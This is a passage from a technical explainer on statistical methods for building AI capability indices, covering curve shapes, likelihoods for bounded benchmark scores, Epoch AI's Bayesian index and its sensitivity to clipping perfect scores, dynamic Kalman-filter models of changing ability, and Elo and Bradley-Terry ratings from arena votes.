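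### An S-curve or a straight line

Ho and colleagues also fitted the simpler curve they had started from, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. Both versions have 253 free parameters: 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus the two that the anchor fixes. They compared the two using AIC and BIC, which are standard measures of fit, and ten-fold cross-validation, which predicts each tenth of the scores from the rest.

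| Measure | S-curve | Clipped line | Better value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R² | 0.864 | 0.868 | higher |
| Mean squared error | 0.0098 | 0.0095 | lower |
| AIC | −6,490 | −6,472 | lower |
| BIC | −5,178 | −5,159 | lower |

The S-curve and the line are tied in practice. Their mean squared errors correspond to typical misses of 9.9 percentage points for the S-curve and 9.7 for the line. AIC and BIC, which describe the fit to scores the model has already used, slightly favor the S-curve. Under the usual least-squares formula, the AIC values correspond to typical misses of 7.12 points for the S-curve and 7.17 for the line.

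The S-curve and the clipped line imply different ability gains for the same score improvement near the ceiling. Going from 90% to 95% takes nearly twice as large an increase in ability as going from 50% to 60% on the S-curve, but half as large an increase on the clipped line. It is hard to tell from the data which curve is right because they are so close together. If an S-curve has a slope of 1, a clipped line through its midpoint that rises 20 percentage points per unit of ability is never more than 8 points away from it, which is less than the typical error in predicting a hidden score.

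Joint fitting offers some protection because a system near the ceiling of one benchmark may score in the middle range of another, where the two curves nearly agree, and those scores help determine its ability. The protection is weakest for the newest systems, which may have few mid-range scores.

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the S-curve being the right shape, but a clipped line predicts hidden scores equally well, so the evidence for equal steps is weak. Ho and colleagues compared the curves only on how well they fit, so their comparison doesn't show whether both would produce the same pattern of growth.

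### How much each score counts

Fitting an S-curve to raw scores can give a considerably different answer from fitting a straight line to their logits when the data are noisy, because the first method measures errors in raw score and the second measures them in logits. The two would agree on perfect data, since the logit turns the S-curve into a straight line.

Suppose a system scores 97% on a benchmark where the predicted score is 99%, and 52% on another where the predicted score is 50%. Both misses are 2 percentage points, so on the raw scale they add the same amount to the sum of squares. In logits the misses are 1.12 and 0.08, so the one near the ceiling adds about 195 times as much. That miss would therefore influence a linear fit on logits far more, even though a few faulty questions could have caused it.

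Least squares on raw scores has the opposite tendency, giving scores near the limits little influence on the estimate, because even large changes in ability hardly affect the expected score there. The expected score changes with ability at a rate equal to the slope times p(1 − p), where p is the expected score as a proportion. This rate is 0.25 times the slope at 50% but only 0.01 times the slope at 99%. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses the same curve and assumes normal noise of constant size, in which case raw least squares makes the best use of the data. In this model, a benchmark's difficulty is the level of ability at which it is most sensitive.

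This causes trouble with new and very hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their model somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, because most of the available scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Suppose a system with ability 2.3 scores 2% and one with ability 2.6 scores 5%. The curve through those two points has a slope of 3.2 and a difficulty of 3.5. If the weaker system had scored 3% instead, the slope would be 1.8 and the difficulty 4.3. That one-percentage-point change raises the estimated difficulty by about as much as the gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3. Lucky guesses by weak systems have the same effect, because they make the fitted curve shallower and so it reaches 50% at a higher ability.

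An unrecognised ceiling can have a similar effect. If faulty questions stop every system at 80%, a curve that must eventually reach 100% can fit the plateau only if the model overestimates the benchmark's difficulty or underestimates its slope. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a rebuild of the index by researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fixes a guessing floor for each benchmark and suggests adding ceilings too, so that saturation is not mistaken for extreme difficulty.

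The weights are also arbitrary because every benchmark score adds one term to the sum of squares, whether it summarises 30 questions or 14,000. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight, although the questions and answers would be the same. A company that publishes its test as five benchmarks would therefore have more influence on the index than one that publishes a single average.

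Fitting the individual questions removes this problem, because each answer then counts once however people group the questions. But subjects with more questions then have more influence on the estimate. Xie and colleagues describe this for MMLU, where professional law has 1,534 questions and college physics has 91, so a single ability fitted to all the answers would depend far more on law. They instead estimate an ability for each subject and define overall ability as the set of scores closest on average to all the subjects, which weights physics and law equally. Both approaches require a decision about how much each subject should matter.

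### Likelihoods made for bounded scores

A likelihood is the probability of the observed scores under given parameter values, so choosing one requires stating an assumption about the noise. Using least squares amounts to assuming normal noise with the same spread everywhere, which can't be exactly right for scores that stop at 100%. Several other noise distributions keep scores within their limits.

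The binomial likelihood applies to counts of right answers and assumes that a system answers every question independently with the same chance of success. Like logistic regression, it needs no clipping. Its main weakness is that it treats the sampling of questions as the only source of noise. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, which gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points at a score of 50%. A 3-point difference caused by a change of prompt would therefore count as an error of seven standard errors, and the fit would distort other estimates to reduce it. The binomial likelihood also doesn't apply to some of the scores in Ho and colleagues' data, such as average progress through a set of games, because they are not counts of right answers.

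A beta likelihood treats the score as continuous between 0 and 1 and adds a parameter for noise, which can include differences in prompts and testing software. As in the binomial, the noise shrinks near 0 and 1. But the beta distribution covers only values strictly between 0 and 1, so scores of exactly 0 or 1 again have to be clipped.

The fractional-response method assumes less. It finds the parameters that minimise the sum, over all scores s with expected value p, of

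−[s ln(p) + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)]

For right and wrong answers, this is the usual negative log-likelihood. It also works as a fitting rule for a score such as 0.63, although it is then not the logarithm of any probability. Papke and Wooldridge introduced this use in 1996. If the curve for the average score is correct, the errors that the rule balances average zero, whatever the distribution of the noise. The analyst calculates standard errors from the observed scatter. The rule also works for scores of exactly 0 and 1.

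The table shows how much information about ability a score contributes under each method's assumptions, relative to a score of 50% on the same benchmark. The beta row assumes noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at a score of 50%. The fractional-response method gives the same relative weights as the binomial if the noise shrinks in the same way.

| Method | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
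| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line on logits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beta likelihood | 1 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Binomial likelihood | 1 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Least squares on raw scores | 1 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The beta and binomial likelihoods give nearly the same relative weight to a score of 90%. At 99%, the beta likelihood gives a score about four times as much relative weight as the binomial does, and about a hundred times as much as raw least squares. Switching from least squares to a beta likelihood therefore means trusting near-perfect scores much more.

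*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) applied the fractional-response method to individual questions. Some evaluations record only whether the system chose the right option, while others record the probability it assigned to that option, so a system that gives the right answer a 60% probability scores 0.6 instead of 1. The method fits the same curve to both kinds of score.

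The paper first tested the method on 100 simulations, each with 100 systems and 100 questions. It compared right-or-wrong answers alone, probabilities alone, one format for half the systems and the other format for the rest, and both formats for every system. Each format used had five measurements per system and question, and the probabilities were less noisy than the right-or-wrong answers by design. Probabilities alone gave the most accurate estimates of ability, difficulty and slope. Using both formats was less accurate than using probabilities alone, despite having twice as many measurements, because the method weighted noisy and precise measurements equally.

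Adding systems to a fixed group had similarly uneven effects. When the group began with 100 systems with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 with probabilities reduced the uncertainty about the questions slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. When it began with 100 systems with probabilities, adding some with right-or-wrong answers at first made the estimates worse. More data can therefore reduce accuracy if the weights ignore differences in noise. The same problem could affect an index that mixes scores from carefully controlled tests with scores from developers' reports.

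The simulations assumed that both formats have the same average at any given ability, but this did not hold in real MMLU records. Takayama and Shimizu combined probabilities from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard with right-or-wrong answers from HELM, Stanford's collection of evaluations, for 6,544 entries in total. Only 22 systems appeared in both sources, and their estimated abilities tended to be higher on the HELM data. Much of the difference disappeared when they converted the probabilities into answers by taking each system's most probable option. For example, a system that assigns 60% probability to the right option on every question has an average probability of 0.6 but answers every question correctly.

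The fractional-response method is therefore robust to wrong assumptions about the noise, but not about the shape of the curve. The shape is the more serious uncertainty for benchmark totals, because the S-curve and the clipped line fit equally well and many scores have floors and ceilings that aren't modelled.

### The Bayesian version of the index

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian model. Álvarez and Barry (2026) explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch wanted better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare systems directly. The new model keeps the same S-curve but produces a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single best value.

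The likelihood is a beta distribution centred on the expected score p, with

standard deviation = 2σ√(p(1 − p))

Each benchmark has its own σ, which is the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. If σ is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%.

A Bayesian model also needs priors, which describe what values are plausible before seeing the data. Epoch AI gives abilities and difficulties a flat prior from −50 to 50 on the model's internal scale, so the prior has almost no effect on the ranking. Slopes and noise levels have log-normal priors, which allow only positive values. The model estimates how much these typically vary using all the benchmarks together, so the estimates for a benchmark with few scores also draw on data from the others. The prior on the noise level σ also makes values near zero improbable, which guards against the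 failure of the beta model in *The Price of Intelligence*, where the noise on some benchmarks could shrink without limit.

The model sets the average difficulty to zero and the geometric mean of the slopes to one. It then draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters and converts each set to the ECI scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A system's published ECI is its average across the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Counting the draws in which one system is ahead of another is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap, because an error in the difficulty of a shared benchmark moves both systems' scores in the same direction.

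The two anchor systems' scores have no uncertainty by definition, so every other system's interval describes its position relative to them. This matters most for systems far from both. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI of 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5. If, on the internal scale, the distance between the two anchors were 10% smaller and Fable's lead over GPT-5 stayed the same, Fable's score would be almost 177. Its interval includes this uncertainty about the size of a point.

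The intervals also depend on the noise model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses the same beta noise but gives each system four abilities. It checks where each actual score fell within the range its model predicted, and finds too many near the middle, which means the predicted ranges were wider than necessary. The same check on Epoch's one-ability model could give a different result, since a single ability leaves more of the variation unexplained.

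Epoch AI includes a system only if it has at least four normalised scores between 10% and 90%, so every included system has some results from the informative part of the curve. Epoch AI keeps all of a qualifying system's scores, including those near the limits, but clips them to between 0.1% and 99.9%. The change of likelihood gives extreme scores more weight than they had under least squares, so the largest revisions are likely to be for systems with several near-perfect or near-zero scores.

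### Perfect scores in the new index

On 17 November 2026, Tim H reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new index depends on the value used to replace perfect scores. The beta distribution helps explain this sensitivity.

Suppose a system has a perfect score on a benchmark with a σ of 10 percentage points, the middle of Epoch's prior for the typical noise level. The table shows how strongly this result favours an expected score of 99% over one of 95%. A value of 1 means the result favours neither. The least-squares row assumes normal noise of 10 points, and the fractional-response row counts the benchmark as one question.

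| Method | 100% clipped to 99% | Clipped to 99.9% | Clipped to 99.99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta likelihood | 1.0 | 9.1 | 84 |
| Least squares on raw scores | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Fractional response | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Under the beta likelihood, a perfect score can either fail to distinguish between the two values or strongly favor the higher one, depending on the clipped value that the analyst chose for convenience to replace 100%. When the expected score is above about 96%, the beta curve in this example rises without limit as the observed score approaches 100%. Moving the clipped value closer to 100% therefore keeps strengthening the evidence for very high ability, and there is no natural place to stop. The clipped value hardly matters under least squares, so the older version of the index largely avoided this problem.

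Taken alone, a perfect score on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and the same σ would put a system about 17 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty if clipped to 99%, 21 points if clipped to 99.9%, and 23 points if clipped to 99.99%. The system's other scores also affect its estimate, so the choice of clipping limit would shift the published value by less. Even a shift of one or two points would be noticeable, because the 90% intervals that Epoch AI published for o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 before the revision were between 2.8 and 5.1 points wide. The new intervals do not cover error from clipping, because every draw uses the same clipped scores.

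Clipping can also affect the ability estimates of systems with no perfect scores. A clipped score influences the benchmark's estimated difficulty, slope and noise, and these affect the estimated ability of every other system that took the benchmark.

Epoch AI kept the limits of 0.1% and 99.9% after the criticism. It could make them less arbitrary by basing the replacement values on each benchmark's number of questions, as the empirical logit does. For benchmarks that report counts, a binomial likelihood with an extra noise term would avoid clipping, and the noise term would keep the largest benchmarks from getting too much weight. The fractional-response rule would avoid clipping for every benchmark, but it is not a full probability model, so it does not directly produce the credible intervals for which Epoch adopted the Bayesian approach. Until Epoch makes one of these changes, the simplest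 safeguard is to refit the index with several clipping values and publish the range of results for each system.

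## Letting ability change over time

The methods described so far estimate a single ability for each system without using dates. To estimate a trend, an analyst has to include time, and how to do this depends on what is changing.

### Whose ability changes

A released system is usually a fixed set of numbers, called weights. Rerunning a benchmark on the same weights a year later should give about the same score, apart from random error and changes in the testing software. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* therefore assumes that a version's capability never changes. If a developer points an existing product name to new weights, the paper counts the result as a separate version.

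An AI service can change a great deal while keeping the same name. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory to estimate the "safety ability" of four successive versions of GPT-3.5. The estimate rose from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.79 in March and 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 in November. A company that tested the service in June and relied on the result for the rest of the year would have missed the fall. Developers can also change a service without changing the model's weights, for example by editing the hidden instructions that the system receives before each conversation.

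A developer's line of systems behaves more like an athlete. Each release builds on the data, code and staff behind the previous one, so its ability should be fairly close to its predecessor's. But the analyst has to decide which releases belong to the line. If a developer releases a large system in spring and a small, cheap one in autumn, a line that includes both will seem to get worse. One solution is to include only the developer's strongest available system.

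*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracks the frontier on each benchmark as the highest score any developer had achieved by each date. It fits two kinds of S-curve and a straight line to these scores and selects among them by AIC, where lower is better. The straight line had the lowest AIC on GSM8K (43.5, against 44.3 for the better S-curve) and on MATH (36.0 against 43.5). Because a rising straight line must eventually pass 100%, it can only describe past scores.

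A record of highest scores is also biased upward, because it favors lucky results. Suppose twenty equally able systems come out one after another, and each should score 50% on a benchmark, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.449 logits, as *The Price of Intelligence* estimated. The best of the first ten will typically score about 67%, and the best of all twenty about 70%. The frontier appears to advance by about 20 points, although no system is better than the first. Abilities estimated from many benchmarks have smaller errors, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

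### Adding time after the fit or inside it

The simplest design is to estimate every system's ability without using dates, then fit a line to the estimates against release date. Ho and colleagues did this for the systems that led the field at release, and found a gain of 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line for three years, to October 2028, adds 1.65 units. The slope also converts gaps in ability into time. The ten best systems were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress at that rate.

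An important advantage of this design is that dates cannot influence the ability estimates, so the model cannot produce a steady trend by assuming one. But an ordinary regression treats every ability as equally well measured, even if one system has thirty scores and another has four. *The Price of Intelligence* pulls imprecise estimates towards the typical ability of systems that entered the market at about the same time. This lets dates influence the estimates slightly, and it can hide the lead of a poorly measured system that really was more capable than its contemporaries.

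The alternative is to model change in ability directly, so that the estimate for one period depends on the periods around it. Political scientists have tried both approaches on legislators, who vote on different bills in each session. According to *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model* (2025), one early method estimated the position of each member of the US Congress separately in every period. Later methods modeled each member's position as a smooth path over time, and a straight line captured most of the movement.

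Linking the periods helps most when each has only a few scores. It is risky when two periods have no systems or benchmarks in common, because the scores then contain no information about how far ability rose between them. A model that assumes small steps will still give an estimate of a small rise, which will look like a finding even though it comes from the assumption.

Neither design works if the ability needed for a given benchmark score changes over time. If a benchmark's questions leak into training data, later systems will score higher on it without being more capable, and both designs will treat the higher scores as progress. *The Price of Intelligence* notes that its price trend would change if its ability scale drifted gradually, but not if the scale were stretched by the same amount in every month. The paper therefore tests whether systems of equal ability score differently on the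 same benchmark.

### The dynamic linear model

The standard way to put movement inside the model is a dynamic linear model, which is a state-space model with two equations:

transformed score = benchmark effect + slope × ability + error

ability now = ability before + step

The first equation is the linear model from earlier, with the benchmark effect equal to minus the slope times the difficulty. The second makes ability a random walk. The error and the step are normal with mean zero, and their variances are the measurement variance and the step variance. The benchmark effects and slopes stay the same in every period, so the model can compare one period with another.

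If these quantities are known, a procedure called the Kalman filter can estimate ability one period at a time. For example, a developer adds one new system to a line each quarter and tests it on a benchmark with an effect of 0 and a slope of 1, so that a logit score is a direct but noisy measurement of ability. Last quarter's ability estimate was 1.0, with a variance of 0.25.

1. Ability may have moved since last quarter, so the filter adds a step variance of 0.11, giving 0.36. The expected ability is still 1.0, which corresponds to a score of 73%.
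2. The new system scores 88.1%, or 2.0 logits, which is 1.0 higher than expected.
3. The measurement variance is 0.24, so the gain (the share of the surprise that the filter accepts) is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.24) = 0.6.
4. The new estimate is 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.6, and its variance is (1 − 0.6) × 0.36 = 0.144.

If the same system also scores 2.0 logits on a second benchmark with the same properties, the filter repeats steps 2 to 4 without adding the step variance again. The gain falls to 0.375, the estimate rises to 1.75 and the variance falls to 0.09. In a quarter with no new scores, the estimate stays the same and the variance grows by 0.11.

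The transformation determines the measurement, so it also affects the result. The table starts from the same prior estimate of 1.0 each time.

| Score and treatment | Transformed value | New estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88.1%, ordinary logit | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 88.1%, guessing floor of 25% | 1.67 | 1.40 |
| 88.1%, ceiling of 96% | 2.41 | 1.85 |
| 100%, clipped to 99% | 4.60 | 3.16 |
| 100%, clipped to 99.9% | 6.91 | 4.54 |

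A full analysis would also apply the new floor or ceiling to the earlier scores and the benchmark effects, which would cancel some of the difference in the first three rows. Most of the effect of clipping would remain, because clipping changes only the perfect scores.

The variance is 0.144 in every row because the filter calculates it from the other variances, not from the score, so estimates of 3.16 and 4.54 would appear equally certain. A useful safeguard is to compare each surprise with its expected size. Here the predicted standard deviation of a measurement is √0.60, or 0.77 logits, so a perfect score clipped to 99.9% is 7.6 standard deviations from the prediction. This suggests a problem with the transformed value more than a sudden leap in ability.

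### Learning the transformation together with the ratings

The dynamic linear model has a long history in sport, where results often depart from a normal distribution. One response is to use the finishing order instead of the scores. Glickman and Hennessy (2015), in *A stochastic rank ordered logit model for rating multi-competitor games and sports*, modelled the ranks and let each competitor's ability follow a random walk. Stokes, Bagga and colleagues (2023), in *A generative approach to frame-level multi-competitor races*, explain that ranks are less sensitive to tactics, such as a runner saving energy in an easy heat, but discard the margins between competitors.

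Che and Glickman (2022), in *Athlete rating in multi-competitor games with scored outcomes via monotone transformations*, kept the scores and estimated the transformation from the data. An earlier talk, *Athlete rating in score-outcome multi-competitor games* (2021), describes the steps most fully. The model first subtracts the average score in each event from every athlete's score, which removes the effect of a hard course or bad weather. It then applies an increasing function and assumes that the transformed score is normally distributed around the athlete's ability minus the average ability in the event.

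The talk tests two families of curves. One is Yeo-Johnson, which is useful here because it accepts negative numbers, and about half the scores are negative after the subtraction. The other is the monotone spline, a weighted sum of curves that each rise over a different part of the scale. The sum's steepness can vary along the scale, but it never falls because the weights cannot be negative.

Fitting the model means finding the curve's parameters, λ, and the ratio of step variance to measurement variance, W. (In the Kalman example, W is 0.11/0.24, or 0.46.)

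1. Choose starting values for λ and W.
2. Transform all the scores with the current curve.
3. Run the Kalman filter through the periods in order. In each period, record how probable the transformed scores were, given only the earlier ones.
4. Multiply these probabilities together, then multiply by the priors and by a term for the slope of the curve.
5. Let an optimisation routine adjust λ and W, and repeat from step 2 until the product stops rising.

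This improves on choosing λ to make the scores themselves look normal, because step 3 evaluates the errors left after accounting for ability. But the final ratings depend on a single best curve, so their uncertainty estimates don't account for uncertainty about the curve's shape.

Che and Glickman estimated λ and W on the earlier part of each dataset and used them to predict later results. They compared the learned transformation with untransformed scores and with a method that ignores margins. For diving and biathlon, that method was the rank model, and the figures are correlations between predicted and actual finishing order. For rugby and fencing, it was labelled GLO, presumably the Glicko rating system, and the figures are the share of winners predicted correctly.

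| Sport | Untransformed | Learned curve | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diving | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Biathlon | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Biathlon relay | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Rugby | 72% | 73% | 70% |
| Fencing | 66% | 70% | 68% |

The learned curve improved predictions in fencing, worsened them in diving and made little difference elsewhere. The talk's initial conclusion is that the rank model is hard to beat on these data, and that scores may help more when data are scarce. AI benchmark data are scarce in this sense, but the idea hasn't been tested on them.

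The method would need two changes for AI benchmarks. Subtracting the event average makes every ability relative to the field, so if all the athletes improved by the same amount, their adjusted scores would stay the same. This is acceptable for choosing an Olympic team, but it would remove the trend in AI ability. A benchmark's questions stay the same every year, so the analyst can estimate one fixed effect for it instead of subtracting the average.

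The analyst should transform the original percentages before subtracting the benchmark effect. Subtracting first puts the ceiling at a different value for each benchmark, so no single curve can correct for it. For example, a score of 100% is 80 points above the average on a benchmark where the average is 20%, but only 20 points above it where the average is 80%.

### Why the likelihood needs the curve's derivative

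Step 4 includes a term for the slope of the curve, known as the Jacobian. Without it, the routine would choose a useless transformation.

Suppose 100 scores have typical errors of 10 percentage points, and an analyst divides every score by 100. The errors shrink to 0.1, and the logarithm of the normal likelihood rises by 100 × ln(100), or about 461. The fit appears far better, although only the units have changed. With a spline transformation, setting all the weights to zero would give every score the same transformed value. A model with equal abilities would then predict every value exactly, and the likelihood would be infinite.

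The mistake is to compare probabilities on different scales. The model should say how probable the original scores are, and the rule for changing variables is

density of the score = density of the transformed score × derivative of the curve

Dividing by 100 gives a derivative of 0.01 for each score. Over 100 scores, this lowers the log-likelihood by 461, which cancels the false gain. A flat curve has a derivative of zero, so the original scores get a likelihood of zero and the routine rejects the curve. The derivative term also penalizes a curve that is nearly flat only at the top, which would make all the leading systems look equal.

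The derivative also allows a fair comparison between fixed transformations. For the logit it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a score of 50%, 11.1 at 90% and 21.1 at 95%. The geometric mean of these three values is 9.8. If a dataset has one score at each of these levels, the logit model fits better than a model of the untransformed proportions only if its typical error, in logits, is less than 9.8 times as large. Comparing AIC values without this adjustment tends to favour whichever transformation produces the smallest numbers.

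### Keeping the outcome's own distribution

An analyst can also leave the scores alone and move the ratings directly. Holý and Černý (2026), in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports*, propose the rule

new rating = old rating + K × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the log-likelihood of the observed result increases with the rating. Statisticians call this the "score", hence the title. The gradient is positive when a competitor does better than expected. K is a constant that scales the adjustment. The rule works with many distributions, including ones for goal differences, draws and complete finishing orders. For a simple win or loss with a logistic curve, it reduces to the Elo rule.

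The fractional-response method described earlier has a gradient of s − p when the slope is 1, where s is the percentage score and p is its expected value. Setting K to 4 happens to reproduce the Kalman example. The expected score is 73.1%, the observed score is 88.1%, and the rating rises from 1.0 to 1.6. A perfect score raises the rating only to 2.08. Clipping that score to 99.9% hardly changes the result, whereas in the Kalman filter, clipping to 99.9% instead of 99% moved the estimate from 3.16 to 4.54.

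But the benefit depends on the distribution. Under a beta distribution, the gradient contains the logit of the observed score, so perfect scores would still need clipping.

Holý and Černý prove that, under certain conditions, ratings tend to move back towards competitors' true skills as those skills change, and that the adjustments in each game add up to zero. The zero-sum adjustment is reasonable for chess players but not for an AI system scored against a benchmark. The benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall each time a system did better than expected, so some of the progress in AI would appear as the benchmark getting easier. The analyst should therefore hold the difficulty fixed.

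Another drawback of a constant K is that the rule does not track uncertainty. It gives a new score the same weight whether the last one came one week or two years earlier, while the Kalman filter's gain would be higher after the longer gap. Sigfrid, Fackle-Fornius and Miller (2024), in *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model*, found this weakness when they used the standard Elo rule to follow students. Their alternative, which estimates the spread of ability among students at the same stage of a course, was more accurate when answers were far apart in time or ability changed quickly.

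A model can keep both the original distribution and a measure of uncertainty. In *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics*, Maystre, Kristof and Grossglauser (2019) replace each result with artificial normal measurements that have nearly the same effect on the estimate. They revise these measurements repeatedly until the values settle, and can then use efficient methods designed for normal data. The answer is approximate, but the time per pass grows only in proportion to the number of results.

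### Dynamic models and AI benchmarks

A limited search of preprints found no study that fits a dynamic model to transformed AI benchmark scores. *The Price of Intelligence* and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* come closest, since both fit a linear model to logit scores, but they treat each system's ability as fixed. Truong and colleagues report that no standard method of AI evaluation lets ability vary over time. They add that developers release new versions without calibrating them against the old ones, and that evaluators rarely run new benchmarks on old systems. Both omissions make it harder to link different periods.

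For well-tested systems, a dynamic model might add little. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* typically estimates a version's ability with a standard deviation of 0.12. Suppose a developer's next release usually differs from its last by about 0.33 on that scale. If both systems' abilities are estimated with that typical precision, the Kalman filter would give about 90% of the weight to the new system's own scores and 10% to its predecessor's. The result would be close to estimating the new system separately, which is easier to explain.

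A dynamic model is more promising for a service tested weekly on a few questions, because each week's score would be too noisy to use alone and the service usually stays the same between weeks.

The analyst also has to decide whether later scores should affect earlier estimates. The filter uses only the scores available at the time. A related procedure, the smoother, revises each estimate using later scores. In the Kalman example, suppose the next quarter's measurement is only 0.8. The filter's estimate for that quarter drops to 1.19, and the smoother lowers the previous quarter's estimate from 1.6 to 1.37. Revising the earlier estimate makes sense for a developer's underlying ability to build good systems, but much less sense for a particular system, because a disappointing successor does not make the earlier system any worse. A test of forecasting should use the filter, because the smoother's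 estimates depend on scores from after the forecast date.

### How much movement to allow

The step variance controls how quickly the estimate responds to new scores. The table shows this effect when the measurement variance is 0.24 and the filter has run long enough for its gain to settle. The last column gives the typical change in the estimate from one period to the next when true ability is constant.

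| Step variance | Gain | Rise in the first period after a jump of 2 | Periods to register 90% of the jump | Typical false change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 12 | 0.09 |
| 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 2 | 0.53 |

With quarterly data, the smallest step variance would make a sudden breakthrough look like three years of gradual progress. The largest would move the estimate by half a unit in a typical quarter even if ability had not changed. No setting avoids both problems, because a single high score could come from either real improvement or luck.

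The GPT-3.5 estimates illustrate the first problem. Suppose each had a measurement variance of 0.24 and the analyst allowed a step variance of 0.11 between versions. The filter would estimate the June version at 0.61 instead of 0.99, and the November version at 0.32 instead of 0.02. The fall would shrink from 0.97 to 0.29, which a user might dismiss.

The data can help choose the step variance, as they do for W in Che and Glickman's method. Sometimes they support almost no change in ability. *A Bayesian Quest for Finding a Unified Model for Predicting Volleyball Games* (2019) let team abilities vary during the 2017/18 season of Italy's top league, but this did not improve the fit, and the estimated changes were negligible. With only a few releases per developer, however, a wide range of step variances may fit the data, so the analyst should report the trend under several.

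A random walk also has no direction because its steps average zero, so the estimate will always lag behind if ability rises steadily. At the gain of 0.49 in the table, the lag is slightly more than one period's progress. Adding a constant growth term to the second equation removes the lag, and the estimated constant is the trend the analyst wanted.

Before any scores are seen, the random walk's uncertainty about ability also grows every period. With a starting variance of 1 and a step variance of 0.11, the variance reaches 3.2 after twenty periods. *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model* warns that this growth can make later estimates too extreme. One remedy is to multiply the previous ability by √(1 − step variance/starting variance) before adding each step, which keeps the variance at its starting value. Here the factor is 0.94, so ability drifts about 6% of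 the way back towards zero each period. Holý and Černý object to such models in sport because the models assume that competitors return to a fixed long-run level. That assumption is even less suitable for AI developers, whose systems have kept improving.

Maystre and colleagues let ability change in more ways, including straight-line growth, variation at several speeds, and abilities that stay constant within a season and jump between seasons. They found that the best pattern differed between sports. This last pattern, constant with jumps, seems to fit AI best, because a system's weights stay the same until the developer replaces them. Progress between releases can also be uneven. The Rosetta Stone abilities given earlier (1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o, 2.51 for o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5) rise by 0.17, 0.74 and 0.14. A random walk tuned to the two small gains would treat the large one as a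 measurement error of more than four standard deviations and smooth much of it away.

When release dates are public, the analyst can allow estimated ability to change sharply at each release and hold it constant in between. All the scores for one version then contribute to a single ability estimate, and a real jump appears at the right date. If a developer updates a service without notice, the analyst has to infer the dates from the scores. Testing more often helps to locate a change, but if the total number of questions is fixed, each test becomes less precise. Truong and colleagues list detecting such changes as an open problem.

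## Computing Elo-type ratings from head-to-head votes

Unlike the methods described so far, which start from a percentage score, an arena starts from a choice between two answers. On Chatbot Arena, now run by a company called Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed systems side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. It had collected about 240,000 votes when *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the design. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,795,852 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

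### From votes to ratings

Elo's rule, which comes from chess, updates two ratings after every vote:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (result − expected score of A)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. K sets the size of the adjustment, and B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

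The final ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1016 and then falls to 998.5, so B finishes 3 points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes 3 points ahead. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that each Elo update is an optimisation step based on a single vote, and that such steps rarely converge. Analysts often shuffle the votes many times and average the results, which masks the order dependence but doesn't change the update rule that causes it.

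A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes together. It finds the ratings that maximise the sum, over all votes, of

result × ln(expected score) + (1 − result) × ln(1 − expected score)

This is the fractional-response rule with vote results in place of benchmark scores. The rule sums over the votes, so their order doesn't affect the ratings. With enough votes and one system's rating fixed, only one set of ratings fits best. Software fits the model as a logistic regression in which each vote is a row with 1 for one system, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest.

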